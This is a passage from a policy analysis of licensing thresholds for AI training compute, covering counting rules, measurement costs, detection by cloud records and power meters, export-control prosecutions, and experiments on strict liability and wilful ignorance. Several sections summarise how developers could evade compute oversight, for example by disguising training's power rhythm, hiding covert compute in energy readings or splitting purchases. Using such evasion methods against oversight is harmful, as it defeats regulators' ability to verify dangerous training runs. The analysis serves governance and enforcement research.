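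A developer must also decide whether to count the computation used to produce the answers a model trains on. With AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, searching for each move took about 540 times as many operations as training on it. Erben and colleagues count the search because the moves depended on the model's current state and would have been of little use for training another model. A developer that counted only the training on those moves would report a tiny fraction of the total.

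### What counts

The three sets of rules agree on some activities and differ on others.

| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | No rule | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | No rule | Leave out | Usually leave out |
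| Running a teacher model for a student to imitate | No rule | No specific rule | Count |
| Combining models | Count all, if developers then train them together | Count all | Depends on how developers combine them |

The Forum and the Commission both exclude compute spent on abandoned experiments. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that final training runs made up only a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If a statute counted all the compute used to develop a model, a laboratory could be far over the threshold before it began the final run. The same principle probably excludes training lost in a crash, because it contributed nothing to the finished model, but neither the Forum nor the Commission mentions that case.

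Synthetic data is text generated by one model to train another. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI describes as an extreme case, generating this data took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training. If the laboratory did the same, its total would be 0.9 × 10^26 under the rule that excludes this compute and about 1.13 × 10^26 under the rule that counts it. The Commission also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer might therefore get back under the threshold by publishing its synthetic data, although it is unclear whether publishing after the training run would qualify.

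Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's detailed predictions, can change the total even more. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It has no specific rule for the compute used to run the teacher, only a general instruction to count whatever contributes to the model's capabilities. If the teacher has three times as many parameters as the student and processes every token, its forward passes use as much compute as all of the student's training. The laboratory's total would then be 0.9 × 10^26 without those passes or 1.8 × 10^26 with them.

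Estimates of a combined model's training compute can differ by a factor of ten, depending on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts model that starts from ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. They would count only the largest of the ten, plus any further training, while the Commission would add up all ten and reach 10^26. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute, but they saw no evidence of this.

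All three would count low-precision operations the same as any others, but Erben and colleagues make a partial exception for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest reducing the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would shrink the laboratory's run to 2.4 × 10^24. But they derived the 0.16 from energy savings, and a chip can use less energy without performing fewer operations.

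Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The Forum and the Commission exclude this repeated work from their counts of training compute. If a laboratory repeats the entire forward pass, its chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A perfectly accurate hardware counter would then show 1.2 × 10^26 operations when the legal total was 0.9 × 10^26, and a prosecutor who relied on the raw reading would charge a laboratory that was under the threshold.

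These rules can change quickly. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) noted that the Commission consulted in 2025 on 10^22 operations as a possible sign that a model is general-purpose. Within months the Commission adopted 10^23, the figure Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave in July 2026. The separate threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change by April. The Commission also warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology develops. A criminal law would need to apply the list in force when a training run began, or a laboratory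 could lose an exclusion halfway through.

### What measurement costs

Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute because compute is so expensive. They do not say what the measurement would cost, but a rough calculation suggests that the amount is small. At $2 per chip-hour, the laboratory's 26 days on 100,000 chips would cost about $125 million. Two engineers measuring compute full-time for a year, at $500,000 each, would add $1 million, or 0.8 per cent, and the laboratory would probably want much of their work anyway. That $1 million is far below the $30 million forecast in the earlier example of wasteful care.

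Complying with a complicated definition of training compute could cost more than the measurement itself. A chip's utilisation figures do not separate the tasks running on it, so a developer that had to exclude some tasks might need to run them on separate machines. If that made the training run 5 per cent more expensive, it would add about $6 million, six times the cost of the engineers. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques, although their own framework contains several exclusions.

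A small group that rents its chips can often tell from its bill that it is below the threshold of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 H100-hours. Even at 100 per cent utilisation, these would yield only 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, less than 2 per cent of the threshold. Reaching the threshold takes at least about 28 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14 million in 8-bit. At the same price, a group that spends less than $28 million on these chips doesn't need to measure its compute to know that it is below the threshold, unless some of the work took place on other people's machines.

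Measurement would be a heavier burden if the threshold were much lower. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000 at these prices, so a $10,000 outside check would add about 7 per cent to the cost.

### Crossing the threshold unawares

An honest developer that trains a dense model from scratch could hardly pass 10^26 operations without noticing, because it chooses the number of parameters and its software counts the tokens. The remaining error is small enough to cover with a modest safety margin. Of the two laboratories compared earlier, the one with a 5 per cent error is more realistic for this kind of run. Before a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, the developer's estimate could plausibly be off by 15 per cent, but the developer can correct it as the run proceeds.

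The most likely exception is a group that starts from another developer's model. Suppose it downloads a model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations, a figure the developer never published, and then spends about $2.8 million adding another 0.02 × 10^26. If the law counts cumulative compute, the group has crossed the threshold, and it could not have known this from measuring its own training.

In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission's guidelines supply substitute thresholds for those who cannot know or estimate the original figure. An American licensing law could borrow both rules.

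For other developers, a clearer definition of training compute would prevent more accidental violations than more accurate measurement would. Better measurement might remove an error of 5 per cent, but the total can change by 25 per cent, 100 per cent or a factor of ten depending on how synthetic data, distillation and combined models are counted. Legislators could publish a list of what counts, with worked examples, and let developers ask for a binding ruling before they start training. The EU's AI Office already encourages informal contact during training, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

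A laboratory that wrongly leaves out its synthetic data is in the same position as the managers who trusted their lawyers about repeated stretches, so a willfulness requirement would probably protect it. But it would also encourage developers to seek lawyers who read the rules generously.

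## How likely detection and conviction are

A generous legal opinion matters only if somebody questions the run. Most of the earlier examples assumed a 50 per cent chance of conviction. That figure is the chance that the authorities detect an unlawful run multiplied by the chance that they then convict the developer. Inspections and record-keeping rules raise the chance of detection, while the mental-state requirement mainly affects the chance of conviction after detection.

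### What investigators can see of a large run

Many developers rent their chips from companies whose records are useful for detection. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their largest computing customers, much as banks must identify account holders. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can add up how much computing each customer has bought without looking at the customer's data.

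A bill shows how much computing a customer bought but not what it was for. Serving a finished model to the public also takes a great deal of computing, and some providers sell "confidential" machines whose contents they cannot inspect. Customers may also split their purchases. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some of their customers responded by making several smaller ones. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to do the same with several cloud companies, and warn that antitrust law may prevent those companies from sharing information. A training run is harder to split than a deposit, though, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, as a safeguard, keeping chips in small groups whose outside connections are too slow for the exchanges that training requires.

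A developer that owns its chips has no cloud bill, but there may be a record of their purchase. Reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 29,000 H100s, and an honest seller would have a record of an order that large. A smuggler might not. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, put the value of one smuggling scheme at $2.5 billion. At an assumed $40,000 per H100, including its share of the server, that would buy about 62,000 chips, enough to reach the threshold in under seven weeks.

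Training also makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, about once a second, because the chips compute together and then slow down to exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an inspector could find this rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. In simulated five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs and gave false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings from data centres that were mainly serving models.

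They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only drastically varying the amount of work between exchanges worked well. The best version of this disguise hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs, although most of the rest would have escaped however long the inspector watched. In a test on a small model, the developer needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality with the disguise. At that rate, matching an ordinary run of 10^26 operations would take nearly 2 × 10^26.

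These results come from simulations because operators keep measurements of whole facilities private. An operator could also smooth the rhythm with a large battery, unless the inspector put another meter behind it. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when offenders are rare. If one in a thousand honest data centres triggered a false alarm, an agency watching 2,000 honest centres and two with hidden runs would expect about two false alarms and two real ones, so an alarm would justify an inspection but not a prosecution.

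Employees might also report a secret run. If each of 100 people who knew about it had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 63 per cent. In practice colleagues share loyalties and fears, so the chance could be well below that. Rewards might raise it. Egan and Heim note that in 2022 Congress increased payments for tips about money laundering.

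Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train a released model from its size and performance. They can't do this when a company keeps the model for its own use, so detection then depends more on meters and employees.

### Two per cent over

None of this would help much to identify a laboratory whose training run finished at 1.02 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory would be billed for about 62 million H100-hours, but utilisation can range from 20 to 60 per cent, so those hours are consistent with any total from 0.44 to 1.33 × 10^26 operations. The run's pattern of power use would also be the same as that of a lawful run at 0.98 × 10^26.

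An operator can still hide work if inspectors measure total energy instead of rhythm. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much hidden work an inspector could rule out from a power reading. The energy per operation depends on the number format and even on the values the chip multiplies. On one Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. An operator can therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

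An inspector with only a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could have done at full speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is a worst-case bound, but a schedule designed to cheat could hide at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. If the inspector can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and other restrictions apply, the bound falls to 0.059.

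The laboratory's 100,000 chips could have performed about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 26 days at full speed. Even an error of 0.059 of that capacity is 0.13 × 10^26 operations, so an inspector who had confirmed a declared total of 0.9 × 10^26 could not rule out a true total of 1.03 × 10^26. This assumes that newer chips behave like the A100.

The finished model would be no more help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) notes that small differences in compute tend to produce small differences in performance. Whistleblowers are also less likely. If only three engineers saw the counter pass the threshold, the chance of a report is 3 per cent on the same assumptions as before.

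The laboratory's own record of parameters and tokens would settle whether a training run exceeded the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which data centres list their workloads, and a trusted facility that repeats parts of a run to confirm that it took place as declared. With such a system, the chance of detecting a small overrun would be close to the chance of an audit, so an agency that audited one run in ten would catch roughly one small overrun in ten.

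### Convictions under the export laws

American export controls are a good test of how having to prove a defendant's mental state affects conviction, because the same unlicensed shipment can lead to a civil or a criminal case. The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty without proving what the exporter knew. A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act requires proof of willfulness and can bring up to 20 years in prison.

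In January 2024 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee issued a report claiming that willfulness was nearly impossible to prove in export cases, and that many cases therefore ended in administrative penalties instead. *A Fresh Look at the “Willful” Intent Standard for Criminal Liability* (Carlson and Huneke, 2024) rejected this as a myth. If courts follow *Bryan*, the legal standard is less demanding than the report implied, since prosecutors need to show only that exporters knew they were breaking the law in some way.

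Several prosecutions since then have ended in guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to the Justice Department. A year later Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty to four counts. These included conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that Sun and two other men had been indicted. One of the other two is a fugitive, and the other, Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges.

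Other cases had reached only the arrest stage when the authorities announced them. In August 2025 the Justice Department accused two people in California of knowingly exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Prosecutors in Florida charged four more with conspiracy, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, whom the Justice Department accuses of using false paperwork and routing servers through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

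Sentences have been far below the maximum. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reported a term of one year and one day for conspiracy, about a twentieth of the maximum under the Act. Courts have been somewhat harsher in cases involving Russia. The Justice Department reported a sentence of 30 months for conspiring to export aviation parts (*Delhi, India Man Sentenced for Conspiring to Illegally Export Aviation Components*), and one of 31 months and a $5,000 fine for a similar conspiracy involving military-grade radios.

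Prosecutors can prove willfulness, at least against people who falsify documents or ship through front companies, because such deception is good evidence that they knew the trade was illegal. But these cases do not show how often investigators find a violation and cannot prove it was willful. According to the Pew Research Center, about 90 per cent of federal defendants pleaded guilty in fiscal 2022 and fewer than 1 per cent won an acquittal at trial. Prosecutors achieve such results partly by avoiding weak cases. If investigators detect 100 violations, and prosecutors charge the 20 with the best evidence and convict 18, prosecutors win 90 per cent of their cases, but the chance of conviction after detection is 18 per cent.

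Prosecutors can also avoid the hardest element, willfulness, by choosing a different charge. The federal smuggling statute covers anyone who exports goods "fraudulently or knowingly" in breach of another law, and does not use the word "willfully". Hsu faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for the export violation, Covering Katy News reported, both below the Act's 20-year maximum.

Civil enforcement is easier to measure in dollars than in cases. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department's export bureau had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal shipments of chip technology to China. A single civil penalty against the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of that, so the total is a poor guide to how many violators paid.

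Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the most the Act allows in a civil case of that size. If the company made a 30 per cent profit on the $126 million of equipment, it gained about $38 million, and the penalty would deter such a sale whenever the chance of paying it was above 15 per cent. A civil penalty that large may deter better than a prison term that prosecutors can rarely obtain. Large companies sometimes face criminal charges too. The design-software company Cadence agreed to pay the bureau $95 million and entered a plea agreement with the Justice Department.

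Congress once removed a willfulness requirement because it was blocking convictions. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler paid off a casino debt with cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, bought at several banks so that they would not report large cash transactions. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew splitting the payments was itself a crime. Congress changed the law within the year, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to evade the reports. Prosecutors could face the same problem with developers who split a training run to stay below the licensing threshold. A legislature could make such splitting an offence whether or not the developer knew it was illegal.

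### A rough estimate

No one has prosecuted an unlicensed training run, so any figure for the chance of conviction is partly a guess. The table gives one set of guesses for a secret run at ten times the threshold, worth $2 billion to its developer, and for the overrun to 1.02 × 10^26, worth $20 million. These guesses apply if the law also requires customer checks and outside power meters, and if the agency audits one run in ten.

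| | Secret run at ten times the threshold | Overrun to 1.02 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 80% | 10% |
| Conviction after detection: strict liability | 90% | 90% |
| Conviction after detection: knowledge | 85% | 20% |
| Conviction after detection: willfulness | 70% | 10% |
| Overall chance: strict liability | 72% | 9% |
| Overall chance: knowledge | 68% | 2% |
| Overall chance: willfulness | 56% | 1% |
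| Fine needed to deter: strict liability | $2.8 billion | $220 million |
| Fine needed to deter: knowledge | $2.9 billion | $1 billion |
| Fine needed to deter: willfulness | $3.6 billion | $2 billion |

The detection figure for the secret run is a little below what the power-meter simulations suggest, because real data centres are messier than simulated ones. Conviction rates for the overrun fall steeply under a knowledge rule because many of the people responsible would not have looked at the counter or would have misread the counting rules. Some of them would be innocent under that rule, so a low conviction rate is not entirely a failure of enforcement.

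On these guesses, moving from willfulness to strict liability cuts the fine needed for the secret run by less than a quarter, but the fine for the small overrun by almost nine-tenths. Auditing more runs has a similar effect on the overrun. If the agency audited half of all runs, the overall chance of detection and conviction under a knowledge rule would be 10 per cent, slightly more than under strict liability with one run in ten audited. Combining strict liability with audits of half of all runs would raise the chance to 45 per cent.

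### Certainty and severity

Raising the chance of punishment may deter more than raising the fine, even when the expected penalty is the same. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more consistent evidence that more certain punishment deters crime than that more severe punishment does. A 2017 review by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary also found that crime responds more clearly to policing than to longer sentences.

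Most of the evidence Nagin reviewed on the certainty of punishment concerns the chance of getting caught, often as a result of putting more police on the street. There is much less evidence that people respond to the chance of conviction once they have been caught. His review therefore supports power meters and audits more than it supports strict liability, which helps the authorities only after they have found the offence.

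This may not apply to AI developers. A car thief may decide in a minute, giving little thought to whether the sentence is five years or ten. A laboratory plans a training run for months and can ask its lawyers what a violation would cost, so it may respond more to the size of a fine than a thief does to the length of a sentence. Still, inspections seem to matter for companies too. In a 2016 review that pooled studies of corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found better evidence for regular inspections, combined with education and cooperation, than for punishment alone.

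The history of bank reporting supports the same conclusion. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports rose sharply across the industry. The penalty was small for a large bank, so other banks were probably reacting to the news of enforcement. This is only one episode, and it also made customers more evasive.

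### What prosecutors do with an easier case

Strict liability could raise the number of convictions by reducing the lawyers' time each one takes. If a case takes 4,000 hours when prosecutors must prove willfulness and 1,000 when they need only prove the total, an office with 20,000 hours can bring 20 cases under strict liability instead of five. This may be the best argument for strict liability as a deterrent. It holds even if developers never change how they measure, as long as they notice the extra prosecutions.

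Under strict liability, prosecutors still decide whom to charge, and they may bring back the mental-state requirement on their own. In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court trusted prosecutors' good sense to spare people who did not deserve punishment. In the cases against drug and device executives that Daval and colleagues found, prosecutors usually alleged personal involvement, although they did not need to prove it. President Trump's order of May 2025 also tells federal agencies to consider civil enforcement for strict-liability offences. A strict-liability crime in the United States could therefore be easy to prove and still produce few convictions.

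If laboratories trusted prosecutors to overlook honest mistakes, strict liability would do less to discourage lawful research and to make laboratories measure carefully. But a cautious executive may not trust prosecutors, since their restraint is only a policy that can change with an election. She would then face the full threat of strict liability even if nobody like her had ever gone to prison.

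Prosecutors might also spend their time on the wrong cases. An accidental overrun at a laboratory with perfect logs might take a week to prove, while a secret run through front companies might take years. Prosecutors who want many convictions will prefer to pursue the laboratory, even though it is the less dangerous offender and, as Arlen's argument implies, the law should reward its record-keeping.

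A strict-liability charge also helps prosecutors in plea bargaining. An executive facing a 10 per cent chance of a ten-year sentence for willful unlicensed training might plead guilty to a strict-liability misdemeanor in exchange for probation, even if she believed she was innocent. Such pleas would increase the number of convictions without showing that more offenders had been punished.

These objections apply mainly to crimes, where prosecutors have wide discretion. If the agency had to impose a civil fine, set by a published scale, for every overrun it confirmed, proof would still take little work and the agency would have much less room to choose among offenders. Prosecutors could then use their 20,000 hours on the secret runs.

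## Experiments and field studies of strict liability

Economists have tested parts of the theory in experiments with students, who had a few euros at stake, and in field studies of companies that handle toxic waste. Almost all of this evidence concerns civil liability, under which someone who causes harm pays damages or a fine but gets no criminal record. It therefore applies more directly to the civil fines in the American bills than to the crimes.

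### Care under strict liability and negligence

Guerra and Parisi note that there are few experiments on liability rules. Most compare how much people spend on avoiding accidents. In theory, someone who must pay for every accident will take the same care as someone who must pay only when negligent, provided the court sets the standard of care at the right level. Kornhauser and Schotter (1990) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* and found that it did not hold. McAdams (1998) reports that subjects took too much care at first and too little later under strict liability, but stayed closer to the best level under negligence. One likely reason is that a negligence standard gives people a target, whereas strict liability leaves them to work out the right amount of care.

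In that experiment, only the person who caused the accident lost anything. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) added a real victim in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*. They recruited 192 students in Jena, most of whom earned 40 units of money, worth about €6.70, by doing sums. In each round, a student could pay 1 unit to cut the chance of an accident from 5 to 1 per cent. An accident cost another student all of their money, either 30 or 50 units.

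Students paid for care 50 per cent of the time with no liability, 66 per cent under strict liability and 70 per cent under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules could be due to chance. Liability increased care by 16 to 20 percentage points. The predicted increase was 100 points, because every student should pay under either liability rule and a selfish student should never pay without liability.

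The design explains part of the shortfall. When theory predicts that everyone or no one will take care, mistakes can only move the result away from the prediction. Angelova and colleagues estimated that students chose against their own preferences about 15 per cent of the time. After allowing for these mistakes, about 41 per cent preferred to take care under no liability, 63 per cent under strict liability and 69 per cent under negligence.

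The stakes were also tiny. For a strictly liable student who could cause a loss of 30 units, taking care cost 1 unit and saved 1.2 on average, a net gain of about 3 euro cents. But students who could cause the larger loss took care no more often, even though it was worth 7 to 10 cents to them.

Liability mainly changed the behaviour of students who described themselves as selfish. They took less care than the other students when there was no liability, but the difference disappeared when there was. If AI laboratories respond similarly, strict liability would have little effect on a laboratory that already measures its compute carefully and more effect on one that doesn't care about the threshold.

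Students who could not fully compensate their victims took as much care as those who could, but the experiment did not test offenders with too little to lose for care to be worthwhile. A strictly liable student benefited from buying care if they had more than 25 units to lose, and every student had at least 35. The start-up described earlier, with $300 million in assets and a prospective gain of $2 billion, has too little to lose for liability to make care worthwhile. In *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, an experiment in which two firms jointly caused harm, limited assets did lead to too little care.

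### When the harmful act is worthwhile

A training run may exceed a threshold and still do more good than harm. *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) reports an experiment on acts of this kind. Its 196 participants, in Québec and Strasbourg, earned about €19 each. In every round, each member of a group of four chose between a harmless act that earned 6 units and a harmful one that earned 14, 16, 20 or 22, depending on luck. The harmful act cost the other three members 12 units in total. Compared with the harmless act, it therefore left the group 4 or 2 units worse off when it earned 14 or 16, and 2 or 4 units better off when it earned 20 or 22.

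Under strict liability, anyone who chose the harmful act paid the 12 units in compensation. Under negligence, people paid only if the act left the group worse off. Enforcement was certain for some groups and had a 50 per cent chance for others. The table shows how often participants chose the harmful act.

| Rule | Group loses 4 | Group loses 2 | Group gains 2 | Group gains 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
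| Strict liability, certain enforcement | 10% | 18% | 83% | 91% |
| Negligence, certain enforcement | 15% | 15% | 94% | 97% |
| Strict liability, 50% enforcement | 42% | 64% | 84% | 97% |
| Negligence, 50% enforcement | 54% | 75% | 99% | 99% |

With certain enforcement, selfish people would choose the harmful act only when it benefited the group, and most participants followed this pattern. With 50 per cent enforcement, selfish people would always choose it because the expected payment is only 6 units, but many participants still refrained. With no law, participants chose the harmful act 88 and 97 per cent of the time in the two cases where it made the group worse off.

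At 50 per cent enforcement, strict liability prevented more of the bad acts than negligence did, but also more of the good ones. Weighting each choice by its effect on the group gives a rough score for each rule. With certain enforcement, negligence achieved about 81 per cent of the possible gain and strict liability about 76 per cent. With 50 per cent enforcement, strict liability did better, achieving 43 per cent compared with 38 per cent for negligence. These differences are small, and the scores leave out the cost of deciding in court whether an act was negligent.

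The third column contains the best laboratory evidence that strict liability discourages worthwhile acts. Someone who could earn 20 units from the harmful act would keep 8 after paying compensation, which is still more than the 6 units from the harmless act. Yet 16 per cent of these participants declined the harmful act under strict liability with 50 per cent enforcement. Fear of being caught can't explain this, since they would have come out ahead even if they had been certain to pay. Concern for the victims doesn't explain it either, since only 1 per cent declined under negligence, where the victims of these acts got no compensation. People seem to have disliked liability itself, or to have taken the duty to pay as a sign that the act was wrong. An AI laboratory's managers might react the same way to a training run that was worth its expected fine.

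Participants could also express disapproval of one another. The experiment gives limited support to Deffains and Fluet's earlier model, in which a conviction under a fault rule damages a reputation more than one under strict liability. When disapproval was free, people who had to pay under strict liability received about as much of it as those who had to pay under negligence, even though those paying under strict liability had mostly acted for the common good. When disapproval cost money, participants under negligence directed it more at people found liable than at others, but participants under strict liability made no such distinction.

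None of these participants faced a criminal conviction. The nearest equivalent is a formal statement of blame, which Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel tested in 2016. According to Deffains and colleagues, Eisenberg and Engel found that a negligence rule works partly through the blame it expresses, separately from the damages, even when there is no human victim. This matters for a compute offence because a 2 per cent overrun has no identifiable victim. It also suggests that a criminal verdict carrying a fine might deter more than a civil fine of the same amount, though how much more is unknown.

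### Fines instead of damages

A licensing law would impose fines, but most of these experiments used compensation. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) compared the two under strict liability. Half of the 308 participants in Bonn could cause an accident, and the other half could only suffer one. Those who could cause an accident started with 750 points, worth €15, and could spend up to 240 to reduce its probability from 100 per cent to as little as 20 per cent. An accident cost the victim 300 points, and the person responsible paid 270, either to the victim or as a fine that went to charity.

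These participants would have minimised their own expected costs by spending 45 points on care, whether they faced a fine or damages. They spent an average of 99 when they faced a fine and 125 when they faced damages. When they had nothing to pay after an accident, they still spent 49, although a selfish person would have spent nothing. Spending 60 points would have minimised the two people's combined costs, so both kinds of strict liability led to more care than was worthwhile.

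Parker's worry about excessive care has some support, although strict liability led to too little care in Jena. The Jena students had only two options and could not spend too much. An AI developer can always add another engineer or another check, so its situation is closer to the Bonn experiment. But spending 99 points instead of 45 cost a participant only about 20 euro cents on average. The same proportional mistake at an AI laboratory would be expensive, and someone would probably notice it.

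The effect of fines depended on where the money went. When Baumann and colleagues shared the fines among the participants instead of giving them to charity, care rose to about the same level as under damages. Other studies disagree about whether fines or damages deter more. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues describe, people said they would be more willing to do something harmful if the payment went to the victim than if it went to the state. The Bonn ranking may not hold for fines paid to a treasury.

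### Avoiding free information

In all these experiments, participants knew the odds. Hamdani's argument against a knowledge rule concerns people who could learn more but choose not to. Psychologists and economists have studied that choice mostly in games without legal rules.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang designed the standard experiment on wilful ignorance in 2007. One player chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When players could see both people's payments, 74 per cent chose the equal split. In a second version, they saw only their own. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Players could click to see the stranger's payments for free, but 44 per cent did not. Among players whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 38 per cent chose the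 equal split.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues found a similar pattern across 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40 per cent of participants avoided information that was easy to get, and generous behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information.

Some players in these games may stay ignorant only because they don't bother to click. Zachary Grossman showed in 2014 that far fewer players stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance than when it was the default. This supports a rule that requires developers to install a compute counter. An engineer would then have to switch the counter off to remain ignorant, and fewer would do that than would fail to install one.

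Ignorance also partly protects people from others' blame. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews experiments and finds that people blame willful ignorance less than knowledge but more than accidental ignorance. In one experiment, participants thought a chief executive who had chosen ignorance would probably have launched a harmful product even with the information. People also assign less blame when the information was expensive. If jurors reason similarly, they will have little sympathy for a laboratory that refused to spend $1 million on measuring a $125 million training run. A strict knowledge rule might still require them to acquit, unless they could find that the laboratory had deliberately avoided the truth.

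Players in these games who looked risked learning something that would make a selfish choice uncomfortable, but they could still make that choice without a penalty. Under a knowledge rule, people at a laboratory that measures its compute may face prison. They therefore have a stronger reason to stay ignorant than the players had, and 40 per cent may underestimate how many would avoid looking. But laboratories also have commercial reasons to measure their compute, and the players had no such reasons to look.

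### The missing test

No experiment appears to vary both the mental-state requirement and the opportunity to learn the relevant fact. Such an experiment would show whether strict liability makes people check that fact more often. Experiments on liability vary the rule but tell all participants the odds. Most experiments on ignorance let participants find out the fact, but don't include a liability rule.

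*Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) reports the closest experiment. In an online game, participants could look up payments that were initially hidden, and some also received an authoritative instruction about how to behave. Whatever the instruction was, those who received one followed it without looking up information that people without one considered important. A clear rule can therefore reduce people's curiosity about the consequences of what they do. However, the participants could obey without the hidden information, whereas a developer must know its total compute to know whether it is obeying a compute threshold.

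The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Students could face the same odds as the laboratory with the 15 per cent forecasting error, with €1 to gain and a €10 fine. They could click a button, for free, to find out whether the act was forbidden. In theory, every student should click under strict liability and none should under a knowledge rule.

The dictator games suggest that the real difference would be much smaller than 100 percentage points. If 60 per cent clicked under a knowledge rule, as in Vu's data, and 90 per cent did under strict liability, the difference would be 30 points. The experimenters could then charge for the click, add a recklessness rule, or punish students who had chosen not to look, which would test Parameswaran's version of willful blindness. They could also vary how likely students thought detection was, since his case for a recklessness rule depends on people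 disagreeing about that.

### Toxic waste and small firms

Unlike experiments, field studies observe real companies with large sums at stake, but the companies' care is hard to see, so researchers have to infer it from accidents. The best-known studies concern hazardous waste. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes companies that sent waste to a contaminated site pay for the clean-up, even if they were careful and followed industry standards. This is civil strict liability, and one company can often be made to pay the whole bill. Many states then passed similar laws, some based on strict liability and others on negligence.

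In work published in 1999 and 2002, Anna Alberini and David Austin used differences between states and changes within them over time to estimate the effect of strict liability on accidental spills. They found that the relation between strict liability and spills depended on the chemical. They also found signs that riskier work had moved to smaller firms, which had less to lose in a lawsuit.

In an earlier study with similar results, published in 1990, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. That is a large effect to attribute to one cause over a period when much else changed. Still, both studies are consistent with the theory of judgment-proof firms. They also show a response that the laboratory experiments could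 not, because the students in them had no way to hand the decision to someone poorer.

A state with many leaking sites has more reason to adopt strict liability and will probably also have more spills, so a simple comparison of states could make strict liability appear to cause the spills that led to it. Alberini and Austin studied why states adopted these laws as well as what the laws did, but no statistical correction can fully make up for the lack of random assignment.

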